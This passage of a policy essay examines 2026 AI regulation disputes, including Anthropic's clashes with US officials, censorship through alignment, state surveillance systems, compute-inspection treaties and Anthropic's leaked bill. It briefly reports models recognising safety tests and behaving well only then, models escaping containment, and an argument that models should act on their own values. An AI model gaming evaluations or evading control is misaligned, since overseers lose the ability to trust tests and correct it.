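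It is unclear how much this hurt Anthropic. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, although Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) says the judges acknowledged evidence of cancelled contracts, departing customers and billions of dollars in projected losses. In September the same court noted that investors reportedly valued the company at over $900 billion. A small company might not have survived the same treatment, and other AI companies have now seen what can happen when a company refuses the Pentagon.

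### The order of 12 June

The second case began just after the White House chose a voluntary approach. On 2 June, Trump signed the order inviting developers to let the government vet frontier models for up to a month before release. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to trusted partners. The next day, Amodei published his proposal for a legal power to block dangerous models. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

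On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using either model without the government's permission. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no practical way to apply a nationality rule to a shared online service. This was the first time the United States had used export controls against particular AI models.

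Officials worried that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic considered the alleged flaw minor and said other public models had similar ones. The company did not deny that a government should be able to block unsafe models. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), it objected that the order did not specify the danger, and argued that such a power should be exercised through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

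Negotiations ended the ban. On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic promised in return to deal with security risks and to work with the government on standards for its future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

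For a few weeks, the United States had something like a licensing system for AI models, although no statute had given Lutnick's department the job of approving them. After a request from the White House, OpenAI also limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. OpenAI said that this should not become the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

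The order may still have been a sensible precaution. Mythos can find and exploit weaknesses in software extremely quickly, and a short delay does little harm compared with a wave of cyberattacks. But the order came in a private letter, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the danger justified it. Lawyers doubted that export controls could cover access to an AI model. Since the two sides settled, no court ruled on that question, and a later government could try the same thing.

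### Would a law written for AI be safer?

In both cases, officials used powers written for purposes other than AI safety. Congress passed the 2018 supply chain law to help keep components from companies such as China's Huawei out of American military equipment. Export controls had covered AI chips but not access to a particular model.

Patel, who had only the first case as evidence, concluded that a government willing to stretch unrelated laws would do worse with one designed to control AI. Supporters of regulation can conclude the opposite, because officials without an AI law relied on laws that contain no standard for judging whether a model is safe. A law that listed the permitted grounds for government action, required officials to show evidence and gave companies a quick court hearing might have protected Anthropic better.

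The rulings on the Pentagon's designation give the supporters some evidence. Anthropic won under the law with narrower wording and lost under the broader one, though both cases arose from the same dispute. The comparison is imperfect because the judges were different and Lin also relied on the constitutional right to free speech. But the appeals court said it did not disagree with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, so the wording seems to have mattered a good deal.

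But officials who want to punish a company need only one legal power that survives in court. Suppose each power has a 30 percent chance of surviving and the court decisions are independent. Officials would then succeed 51 percent of the time with two powers and 83 percent with five. A well-drafted AI law would give them another power to try unless Congress also stopped them from using the older ones for the same purpose. The fair statutory process Anthropic has requested would therefore solve only part of its problem.

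Courts are also slow. The appeals court ruled in September, about six months after the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days. In June, the company had to switch off its best models within hours.

Two cases from one year, involving one company and one administration, are too few to estimate how often governments would abuse an AI law. Patel is also open about his uncertainty, and says he changed his mind several times while preparing the essay. He accepts that some regulation is probably inevitable and that coordination could reduce some of the risk, but he can't think of a design that wouldn't tempt a government to take control.

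### Rules about what models may say

China's AI rules are the clearest example of regulation that serves political control. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) describes measures from August 2023 that require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and prohibit content that threatens national unity or harms the nation's image. The internet regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives safe answers, as well as 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989.

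The procedure is much like safety testing in other countries, where a company also writes a set of dangerous requests and checks that its model refuses them, but different people choose the requests, for a different purpose. China is weaker evidence that a safety law will *turn into* censorship, because the government already censored newspapers, search engines and social media, and its AI rules had political aims from the start. A country with a free press and independent courts would have to change more before a safety law there led to censorship.

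The technical methods are the same in both cases. AI companies use *alignment* methods to make models behave in line with chosen intentions and values, and Ball and Hackemann argue that these methods work equally well for a censor:

| Stage | Use for safety | Use for censorship | Difficulty | Depth of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the training data | Leave out unsafe material | Leave out a historical event | High, since the developer must train the model from scratch | The model never learns the facts |
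| Further training | Reward refusals to help make a bomb | Reward refusals to criticise a ruling party | Moderate | Lasting, though more training can undo it |
| Controls while the model runs | Filter out dangerous answers | Filter out political answers | Low | Superficial |

Censorship can also spread to models whose developers never intended it. Western models give somewhat censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the text available in that script.

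Companies can also misuse alignment methods on their own. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from his company's model Grok that he disagreed with, and its tone soon changed. American officials have also pressed companies, for example to remove instructions about diversity from their models. Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue because it prevents serious harm. They recommend competition between many models and audits that let outsiders check which values a company has built in.

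This makes the list of requests that AI systems must refuse one of the most sensitive parts of an AI law. A published list limited to weapons and cyberattacks would be hard to misuse without being noticed. A secret list, or a duty to prevent "harmful content" that officials can redefine, would give a government much of the power China's regulator has.

Patel argues that AI soldiers and police that always followed orders would remove a check on power that comes from people using their own judgment. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and broke protocol by not passing it on. In 1989, East German border guards did not fire on the crowds crossing into West Berlin. A regulator who fears losing control of AI nevertheless has good reason to want obedient models, and might treat a model that refused orders as defective. Patel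 thinks models should have robust moral values of their own, which companies would publish so that outsiders could compare them. He thinks it would be very dangerous for a government to choose those values. He admits that his own proposal also has an obvious danger, because a model that acts on its own values is close to what safety researchers mean by a misaligned one.

### Weak limits on the state's own AI

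Governments already use narrower AI systems to watch and control people, in democracies as well as dictatorships. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six of them, using public sources to trace each through ten stages, from the original idea to its current use:

| System | Country | Purpose | A weakness in its safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reading licence plates | Police must record why they search, but often write something vague |
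| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Operators have wide discretion over when its use is proportionate |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
| Lavender | Israel | Identifying targets in Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each target |
| IJOP | China | Policing in Xinjiang | It treats ordinary behaviour, such as donating to a mosque, as suspicious |
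| Sfera | Russia | Face payments on the Moscow metro | Privacy law exempts the police and intelligence services |

Sania and colleagues found many of the same features enabling repression in democracies and dictatorships, though they had expected large differences. These features included databases that officials combined for new purposes and human checks that people ignored. The best example of a change of purpose is Sfera, which Moscow introduced to make paying for the metro easier. By 2022, the police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. The police also detained former protesters preemptively before public holidays.

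The study can't show how common such abuses are. Sania and colleagues selected systems that had enough public documentation, and they looked for features that enable repression before looking for ones that prevent it. The six systems also differ enormously in the harm they do, from a welfare check in Amsterdam to mass detention in Xinjiang. But Amsterdam's experience is encouraging. The city tested SlimmeCheck in a pilot, let outsiders evaluate it and published the results. It then dropped the system after a series of bias audits.

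None of these systems needed a law on frontier AI. In several cases the problem came from missing rules or from exemptions for the police, so repealing AI regulation would not remove the danger and might add to it. Frontier AI laws have a similar gap, because they mostly restrict companies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A law that restricts companies but not the state could shift power towards the state, even if every official applied it honestly.

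### Inspecting the world's computers

A worldwide ban would need much more inspection than a national law. International inspectors have checked stocks of nuclear material for decades without watching ordinary homes, because almost nobody keeps enriched uranium at home. But the graphics chips people use for computer games can also train AI models, so enforcing a ban might require watching homes too.

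Howard argues that a limit on computing power can't be enforced without policing personal computers. When he wrote in 2023, the world had more computing power in gaming machines than in AI, and volunteers had already linked their home computers over the internet to run large scientific calculations. He quotes Yo Shavit, a researcher who favours monitoring chips, as calling surveillance of individuals' own computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds", but replies that nothing less would work.

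The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and let people keep up to 16 high-end chips outside monitored facilities. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40 percent of that, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. So at first, inspectors could ignore small collections of chips and concentrate on large data centres, which are hard to hide.

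Home computers are a greater challenge. If a good gaming machine performs 10¹⁴ operations a second and slow internet connections waste nine tenths of that, about 3,200 such machines could complete the banned training run in a year. Recruiting thousands of volunteers without any government noticing would be difficult. Several 2025 models also exceeded the same limit without becoming superintelligent, so the treaty has some margin for error. Howard's claim therefore seems too strong at the start.

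It becomes more plausible over time. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months, training the same model will take only a sixty-fourth as much after four years. Sixteen chips could then train it in about four weeks, and 50 gaming machines could do it in a year. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of computers. The draft treaty's limits on research are meant to prevent this, but they also need enforcement, and checking what scientists study and publish threatens freedom more directly than counting chips does.

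A government could easily abuse these powers. It could use a register of chips to find out who can run AI that it doesn't control, and it could expand a list of forbidden research topics. Rival countries would have some reason to object if a member misused the inspections abroad, but much less reason to care how it treated its own citizens.

Scher and colleagues still think the present course carries more authoritarian risk than their treaty. The main reason, which Malo Bourgon gave on the podcast Clearer Thinking, is that whoever built a superintelligence and could still control it would be enormously powerful. Bourgon, who runs the institute that published the draft, worries about this even apart from the danger of extinction. On this view, a treaty gives governments more power to inspect, but an unregulated race could give one government or company power over everyone else, possibly for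 a very long time.

Patel, by contrast, expects many companies to stay close enough behind the leaders that no single one can dominate, so he would fear a body that controls all of AI more than the race itself. But he says that if one developer did pull so far ahead that it could take over the world, it would be unacceptable for that developer to be a private company. He and Bourgon disagree more about how likely the race is to concentrate power than about whether concentrated power is dangerous.

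## Weighing the two dangers, and rules that can be reversed

Bourgon fears an unregulated race more than a powerful regulator, while Patel fears the regulator more. To compare their fears, we need a calculation that includes both catastrophe and lock-in.

### One calculation for both dangers

Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe, and *l* the chance that the world gets locked into a bad state if there is no catastrophe. Let *d* be the share of the future's value that lock-in destroys, and *c* the rule's other costs, such as delayed medicines, measured on the same scale. A future that escapes both dangers is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0, so the expected value is

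(1 − *p*)(1 − *d* × *l*) − *c*.

Permanent loss of human control already counts towards *p*, so *l* has to leave it out.

In an invented example, a rule cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 10 to 7 percent but lowers the future's value by 0.005 in other ways. Lock-in would destroy 80 percent of the future's value, and its chance without the rule is 5 percent. The future is then worth 0.9 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.864 without the rule and 0.93 × (1 − 0.8 × *l*) − 0.005 with it, where *l* is the chance of lock-in under the rule. The second value is higher only if *l* is below about 8.2 percent, so the rule is worth having if it adds less than about three percentage points to the chance of lock-in.

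That limit depends heavily on how bad lock-in would be:

| Share of value lock-in destroys (*d*) | Highest chance of lock-in at which the rule is worth having |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 8.2% |
| 100% (as bad as extinction) | 7.5% |
| 200% (as far below extinction as a good future is above it) | 6.2% |

If lock-in were vastly worse than extinction, the rule would have to reduce the chance of lock-in from 5 percent to about 4.8 percent. Keeping it at 5 percent would not be enough, because the rule lets more futures survive and some of those would be locked in.

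People who argue about lock-in often have different values of *d* in mind. A permanent ban on advanced AI might leave a world much like today's, so *d* would depend on how much better AI could have made it. For wolajacy, never developing superintelligence is worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Someone content with the present world would choose a much lower *d*. A permanent dictatorship that tortured its subjects could have a *d* above 100 percent.

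The chance of lock-in without the rule matters too. If an unregulated race had a 10 percent chance of ending in a permanent dictatorship, the limit in the invented case would rise from 8.2 to about 13 percent. Some rules, such as a ban on secret loyalties in military AI, might lower both dangers and so avoid the tradeoff.

### Three positions as different inputs

Katja Grace thinks stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than avoiding too much regulation, whose stakes she calls "minuscule" by comparison. She gives no figures, but suppose a halt would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 50 to 10 percent. With the other numbers unchanged, the halt would be worth having unless it raised the chance of lock-in above 58 percent. Her conclusion is therefore very robust if the danger is that large and a halt would remove most of it.

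It is less robust for a rule that removes only three points of risk. The 2023 post *Bostrom Goes Unheard* puts the chance that a pause would become permanent at more than 1 percent, and at less than 10 percent if AGI is not too hard to build and civilisation survives the next few decades. Adding this to the 5 percent in the invented case gives a 6 to 15 percent chance of lock-in, a range that includes the 8.2 percent limit. In the same post, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts that society could overshoot but thinks it much less likely than doing too little. Another person quoted in the post says people who overshoot would have a thousand years to correct the mistake. That is a good argument for a low *l*, but it assumes that someone would still be able to correct the mistake.

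Grace also expects that badly designed rules will mostly slow AI down by accident, which she considers a small harm. Some will do that, but a bad rule could also leave *p* unchanged, as in the backfiring game, while giving officials a power they keep.

Bostrom's case for a late, short pause depends on a much higher *c*. In one of his examples, the launch risk falls from 50 to 26 percent during the first 16 months of a pause, but takes another five years to reach 20 percent. If only people alive today count, the share of them who die while waiting is a rough measure of *c*. That share is about 3 percent for the short pause and 15 percent for the long one. Assuming a 5 percent chance of lock-in in every case, launching immediately is worth 0.48, the short pause 0.68 and the long pause 0.62. These values don't include the extra time a long pause gives officials to entrench it, which would lower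 its value further.

With the same *c*, the rule in the invented case would not be worth adopting. A 16-month delay that removed only three percentage points of risk would be worthwhile only if it also *lowered* the chance of lock-in, to about 4.4 percent. For someone who includes a million years of future generations, however, a 16-month delay loses almost nothing, and even a 50-year delay loses only 0.005 percent of the total.

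Ben Thompson, of the technology newsletter Stratechery, called Amodei's pacing plan unrealistic and thought it was mostly aimed at political control of AI. He would rather gamble on people finding a way through than accept a national or global regime for regulating intelligence, and writes that "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

Thompson's objection doesn't depend on lock-in, because people would lose some freedom from the day the regime began. Suppose the rule in the invented case left the chance of lock-in at 5 percent but made life slightly worse for everyone who lived under it. A permanent rule would be worth having only if that loss were below about 2.7 percent of life's value. If the rule lasted for a tenth of the future, the loss could be as high as 27 percent. So people who share Thompson's values should care a great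 deal about whether a rule ends.

They should also care whom it restricts. Requiring five companies to admit auditors hardly limits an ordinary person's freedom, but inspecting home computers could limit it severely. An unregulated race might also end in a dictatorship, so the gamble would risk people's freedom as well as their survival.

### The value of deciding later

When people can't agree on *p*, *l* or *d*, a natural response is to keep options open until they know more. *Option value* is what someone gains by being able to postpone a choice. For example, a refundable train ticket is worth paying extra for if the traveller may learn tomorrow that their meeting has been cancelled.

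Launching a superintelligence removes the option of not having launched it, but a pause can also remove an option, if nobody is able to restart development. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a superintelligence would be safe and a 20 percent chance that it would kill everyone. Launching now is worth 0.8. A world that never gets advanced AI is worth 0.2. If waiting ten years costs 0.01 and reveals for certain whether the system is safe, people can launch it only if it is. Waiting is then worth

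0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.83.

This is a gain of only 0.03, so it would disappear if the pause had more than about a 4.7 percent chance of becoming permanent. The limit changes with the other assumptions:

| Change to the example | Highest chance of a permanent pause at which waiting is better |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| The evidence exposes only half of dangerous systems | 1.6% |
| Researchers can make any system safe within the ten years | 24% |
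| A world without advanced AI is worth 0.8 instead of 0.2 | 94% |

So policymakers who want to keep options open still have to judge which option is more likely to disappear, how much people will learn in the meantime and how bad each mistake would be before they can decide whether to wait.

Economists who agree on the value of learning about AI's harms before making a final commitment can still recommend opposite speeds of adoption, depending on how they think people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman favour slower adoption because evidence about disasters arrives with time. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), contrasts this with work by the economist Joshua Gans, who argues that people learn about AI's harms by using it. That may justify adopting it faster, as long as people can reverse the decision.

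Some measures preserve options without stopping anything. Amodei writes that Anthropic used to concentrate on measures like these, such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and collecting data on jobs. He now thinks they are not enough. They can help a government react sooner, but they preserve the option of stopping only if somebody has the legal power and the staff to use it in time.

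### Expiry dates

An expiry date ends a law unless the legislature votes to renew it, so the law's supporters have to find a majority again. In 1994, for example, Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. It did not renew the ban, which ended in 2004.

An expiry date can improve a rule even if it makes the rule less effective. In the invented case, suppose a permanent rule would raise the chance of lock-in to 9 percent. The future would then be worth 0.858, less than the 0.864 without a rule. A rule that expires might lower the chance of a catastrophe only to 8 percent, because it could lapse too soon, but it might also raise the chance of lock-in to just 6 percent. The future would then be worth 0.871.

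Renewal can become routine, though. The Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, had 16 surveillance provisions that were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly and then made 14 permanent. If a legislature reviews a law every five years and renews it 80 percent of the time, the law has about a 1 percent chance of lasting a century. With a 95 percent renewal rate, the chance rises to 36 percent.

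A law that is easy to end may also end while the danger is still growing. If the law has an 80 percent chance of renewal at each review, it has a 36 percent chance of lapsing by the second. Companies that expect this might stockpile chips and wait for the law to lapse. A review every few years with a fast vote seems a reasonable compromise for a pause or a licensing power, but it would add little to a simple disclosure duty, which is much less likely to lock anything in.

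An expiry date can also apply to only one part of a law. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that later gave rise to the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In return, developers would have had federal duties on transparency, incident reports and independent verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

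Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework on frontier AI safety yet, but thought its override of state laws made it harmful on balance as written, even with the three-year limit. Timing is part of the difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that nobody has yet developed the necessary evaluation methods, measures of self-improvement and loss of control, or a supply of certified assessors. If Congress overrode state laws at once and these took two years to build, neither level of government would be checking much for two of the three years. Starting the three-year override only once the federal system works would avoid that gap.

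### Triggers tied to test results

A trigger tightens a rule when a test shows danger and relaxes it when the danger has gone. A company with safe models would face few restrictions, and a pause would end when specified results arrived, not when officials felt ready. Bostrom's simulations, in which tests improved the outcome in all eight scenarios, support this idea, but they assume the AI system doesn't cheat on the tests.

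Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of those but also wrongly flags 20 percent of the harmless ones. A government using the test would stop 8 dangerous models and 18 harmless ones, and miss 2 dangerous ones. If the dangerous models recognised the test half the time, as OpenAI's Astra could, and behaved well whenever they did, the test would catch only 4 of the 10.

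The law also has to specify what happens when a test result is unclear. If development may continue, companies benefit from inconclusive tests. If it must stop, the trigger could hold back AI for as long as California's waste condition has held back nuclear plants. The law could require different assessors to run a second test within a fixed time, and pause development until they finish. That would limit the delay, but it would not help if no existing test could answer the question.

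### Approval in stages

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a system more like drug approval. They model a single developer who expects less harm from AI than the rest of society does. The regulator first either approves a model for general release or requires a trial and sets the number of users. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the model to everyone or must withdraw it.

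This can work better than a tax. Suppose, for example, that a model is worth 10 to each user and does harm of either 2 or 22 per user. Society thinks the two are equally likely, so it expects harm of 12 and would refuse a full release. The developer sees only a 10 percent chance of the greater harm, so it expects harm of 4. Even if it had to pay for all the harm that occurred, the developer would release the model to everyone at once, because it expects to gain 6 per user.

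A trial with 5 percent of users would lose an average of 0.1 per person across the whole population. If the trial revealed the true harm, the regulator would approve the harmless version, for a gain of 8, and withdraw the harmful one. The expected gain would then be about 3.9, compared with 0 for a ban and a loss of 2 for immediate release.

The regulator could instead tax the developer in advance for the harm that society expects. Guerreiro and colleagues find that such a tax can produce the right decision about full release but may encourage too much experimentation first. The regulator would need to know the developer's private beliefs to set the right taxes, but not to set the size of a trial.

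A trial may not produce useful information. In the model, the chance that it does is (*μ*/*κ*)^*α*, where *μ* is the number of users in the trial, *κ* is the number that guarantees useful information, and *α* determines how the chance grows with the size of the trial. If *κ* is a million, a trial of 250,000 people has a 25 percent chance of success when *α* is 1, and a 50 percent chance when *α* is 0.5. Some uncertainty remains even after a successful trial, because certain harms appear only in the long run.

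Britain's financial regulator started a scheme of this kind in 2015, letting firms test new products on limited groups of customers. More than 50 financial regulators have since adopted similar schemes, and regulators have also used pilot programmes for self-driving cars. These examples show that staged approval is practical, but they don't show how much harm it has prevented.

The result depends on being able to withdraw the model after the first stage without lasting damage. That is plausible for a chatbot that gives poor financial advice, but it fails for a model that people have downloaded or one that escapes during the trial. The break-ins of July 2026 happened before the models had reached any customers, so staged approval for frontier AI would have to begin with a company's internal use, not with the first public users. It would also give the regulator a lasting power to approve or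 refuse every new model, the power Patel and Howard fear most.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

A draft bill from Anthropic shows how hard it is to limit that power without making it useless. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, after the company showed it to a few congressional offices. It is based on the framework Anthropic released with Amodei's essay in June. The draft would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and accept regular outside evaluation, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

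Critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte and Trahan had introduced it in July. The main differences come from Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, from Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026), and from comments by Charlie Bullock that thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, collects:

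| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act of July |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Certify themselves and register with the Commerce Department | Need a licence |
| Blocking a model | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal judge | The commerce secretary can issue emergency orders |
| Power to write detailed rules later | Almost none | Strong |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden, and states may not suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Overridden |
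| Evaluators' access to information | Better | Weaker |

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in California's SB 53 (50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage). CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* lists three permitted sources of that risk: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. Exame adds a fourth, automated research that makes those dangers worse. These narrow definitions would make the draft, like SB 53, hard to use against political speech, and the two supply chain rulings suggest that narrow wording can hold up in court.

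But a narrow definition can exclude early warnings. No incident that AI companies have disclosed came near $1 billion in damage. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, complains that the Hugging Face break-in would not have triggered anything in Anthropic's draft bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied to critics that the draft does require a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. So the complaint applies better to the power to block. A law could set a low threshold for reports and inspections and a high one for shutting a model down, since an unnecessary report does much less harm than an unnecessary shutdown.

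According to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, criticized the draft from the other side, saying that its lower threshold for counting a model as frontier AI could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups. The revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's June framework, which Baker Botts also describes, would have exempted most start-ups.

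**Court review.** The Commerce Department would have to explain to a federal court in Washington why no milder measure would do. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. He was "viscerally angry" about the bill, and thinks it would protect people less than existing law does.

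Calvin is right that the list is lopsided. It is like requiring a judge to consider the cost of evacuating a building but not the chance of a fire. A judge would presumably consider the danger anyway, but a developer's lawyers could use the wording to argue for delay.

After its two clashes with the government in 2026, Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved. Bullock accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might still weaken emergency powers if they didn't trust the president to use them responsibly. Cimino compares the draft's procedure to those for urgent workplace and chemical dangers. thezvi replies that workplace safety law lets the government obtain a temporary order before the employer has been heard, and that the government must be able to act at least as fast on frontier AI because some of its harms are permanent.

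A short-lived emergency order could meet both concerns. Suppose a dangerous model has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster each week it runs. If a court takes four weeks to decide, the risk reaches almost 8 percent. Letting the department stop the model at once would remove most of that risk, and having the order lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it would limit the damage from a baseless order. American federal courts already put a 14-day limit on most temporary orders that they issue without notifying the other side. Congress would also have to stop officials from issuing one order after another.

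The draft may not protect companies from the kind of treatment Anthropic received. CNA reports that it bars every other federal agency from suspending a model. But Cimino says the draft doesn't replace export controls or the government's other national security powers, and Exame reports that it preserves powers under other laws. If so, a president could still issue an order like June's, while officials with a genuine safety concern would face a harder process.

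Developers could pay their own private evaluators if the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. Bullock expects that, without licences, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

The model of private regulators by Bova and colleagues supports this concern. In the model, a flat fee gives regulators no reason to do good work, because careful regulators earn the same fee as careless ones but have higher costs. Suppose the fee for an evaluation is $10 million, and doing it carefully costs $5 million more than doing it badly. A careless regulator then makes $5 million more than a careful one. But if regulators lose the fee when they miss something they should have caught, and a careless regulator's mistakes are discovered 60 percent of the time, a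 careless regulator earns $4 million on average, while a careful one earns $5 million after the extra cost.

This works only if someone can discover the mistakes. Bova and colleagues find that, when the risks are uncertain, a market of private regulators balances safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation does. But the government must still be able to monitor the market closely. Private evaluators therefore leave officials with fewer decisions to make, but those officials still need expertise. Private evaluation also creates an industry that benefits from keeping evaluations compulsory, although competition between evaluators makes it harder for any one of them to become a gatekeeper.

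Hashim calls the draft bill remarkably rigid, because it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. That gives officials less discretion to abuse. But because the bill would override state laws, only Congress could correct a mistake in it, and Congress has yet to pass any law on frontier AI. A weak rule can also become entrenched if the companies that benefit from it have the money to defend it.

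States would also lose the ability to act when the federal government doesn't. Eight of them are already asking a court to stop OpenAI from testing more advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. Stricter state laws would let the rest of the country compare the effects of different rules, as cheap flights within California and Texas once did for airline regulation.

Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's law, noted that the draft does not meet Anthropic's own condition for overriding state laws. In June the company had said that Congress should override them only with a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways.

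Two days after the leak, Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). He promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He also said Anthropic would reconsider the risk thresholds and look for ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. Licensed evaluators and a short emergency order would address much of the remaining criticism without giving officials open-ended power over what models may say.
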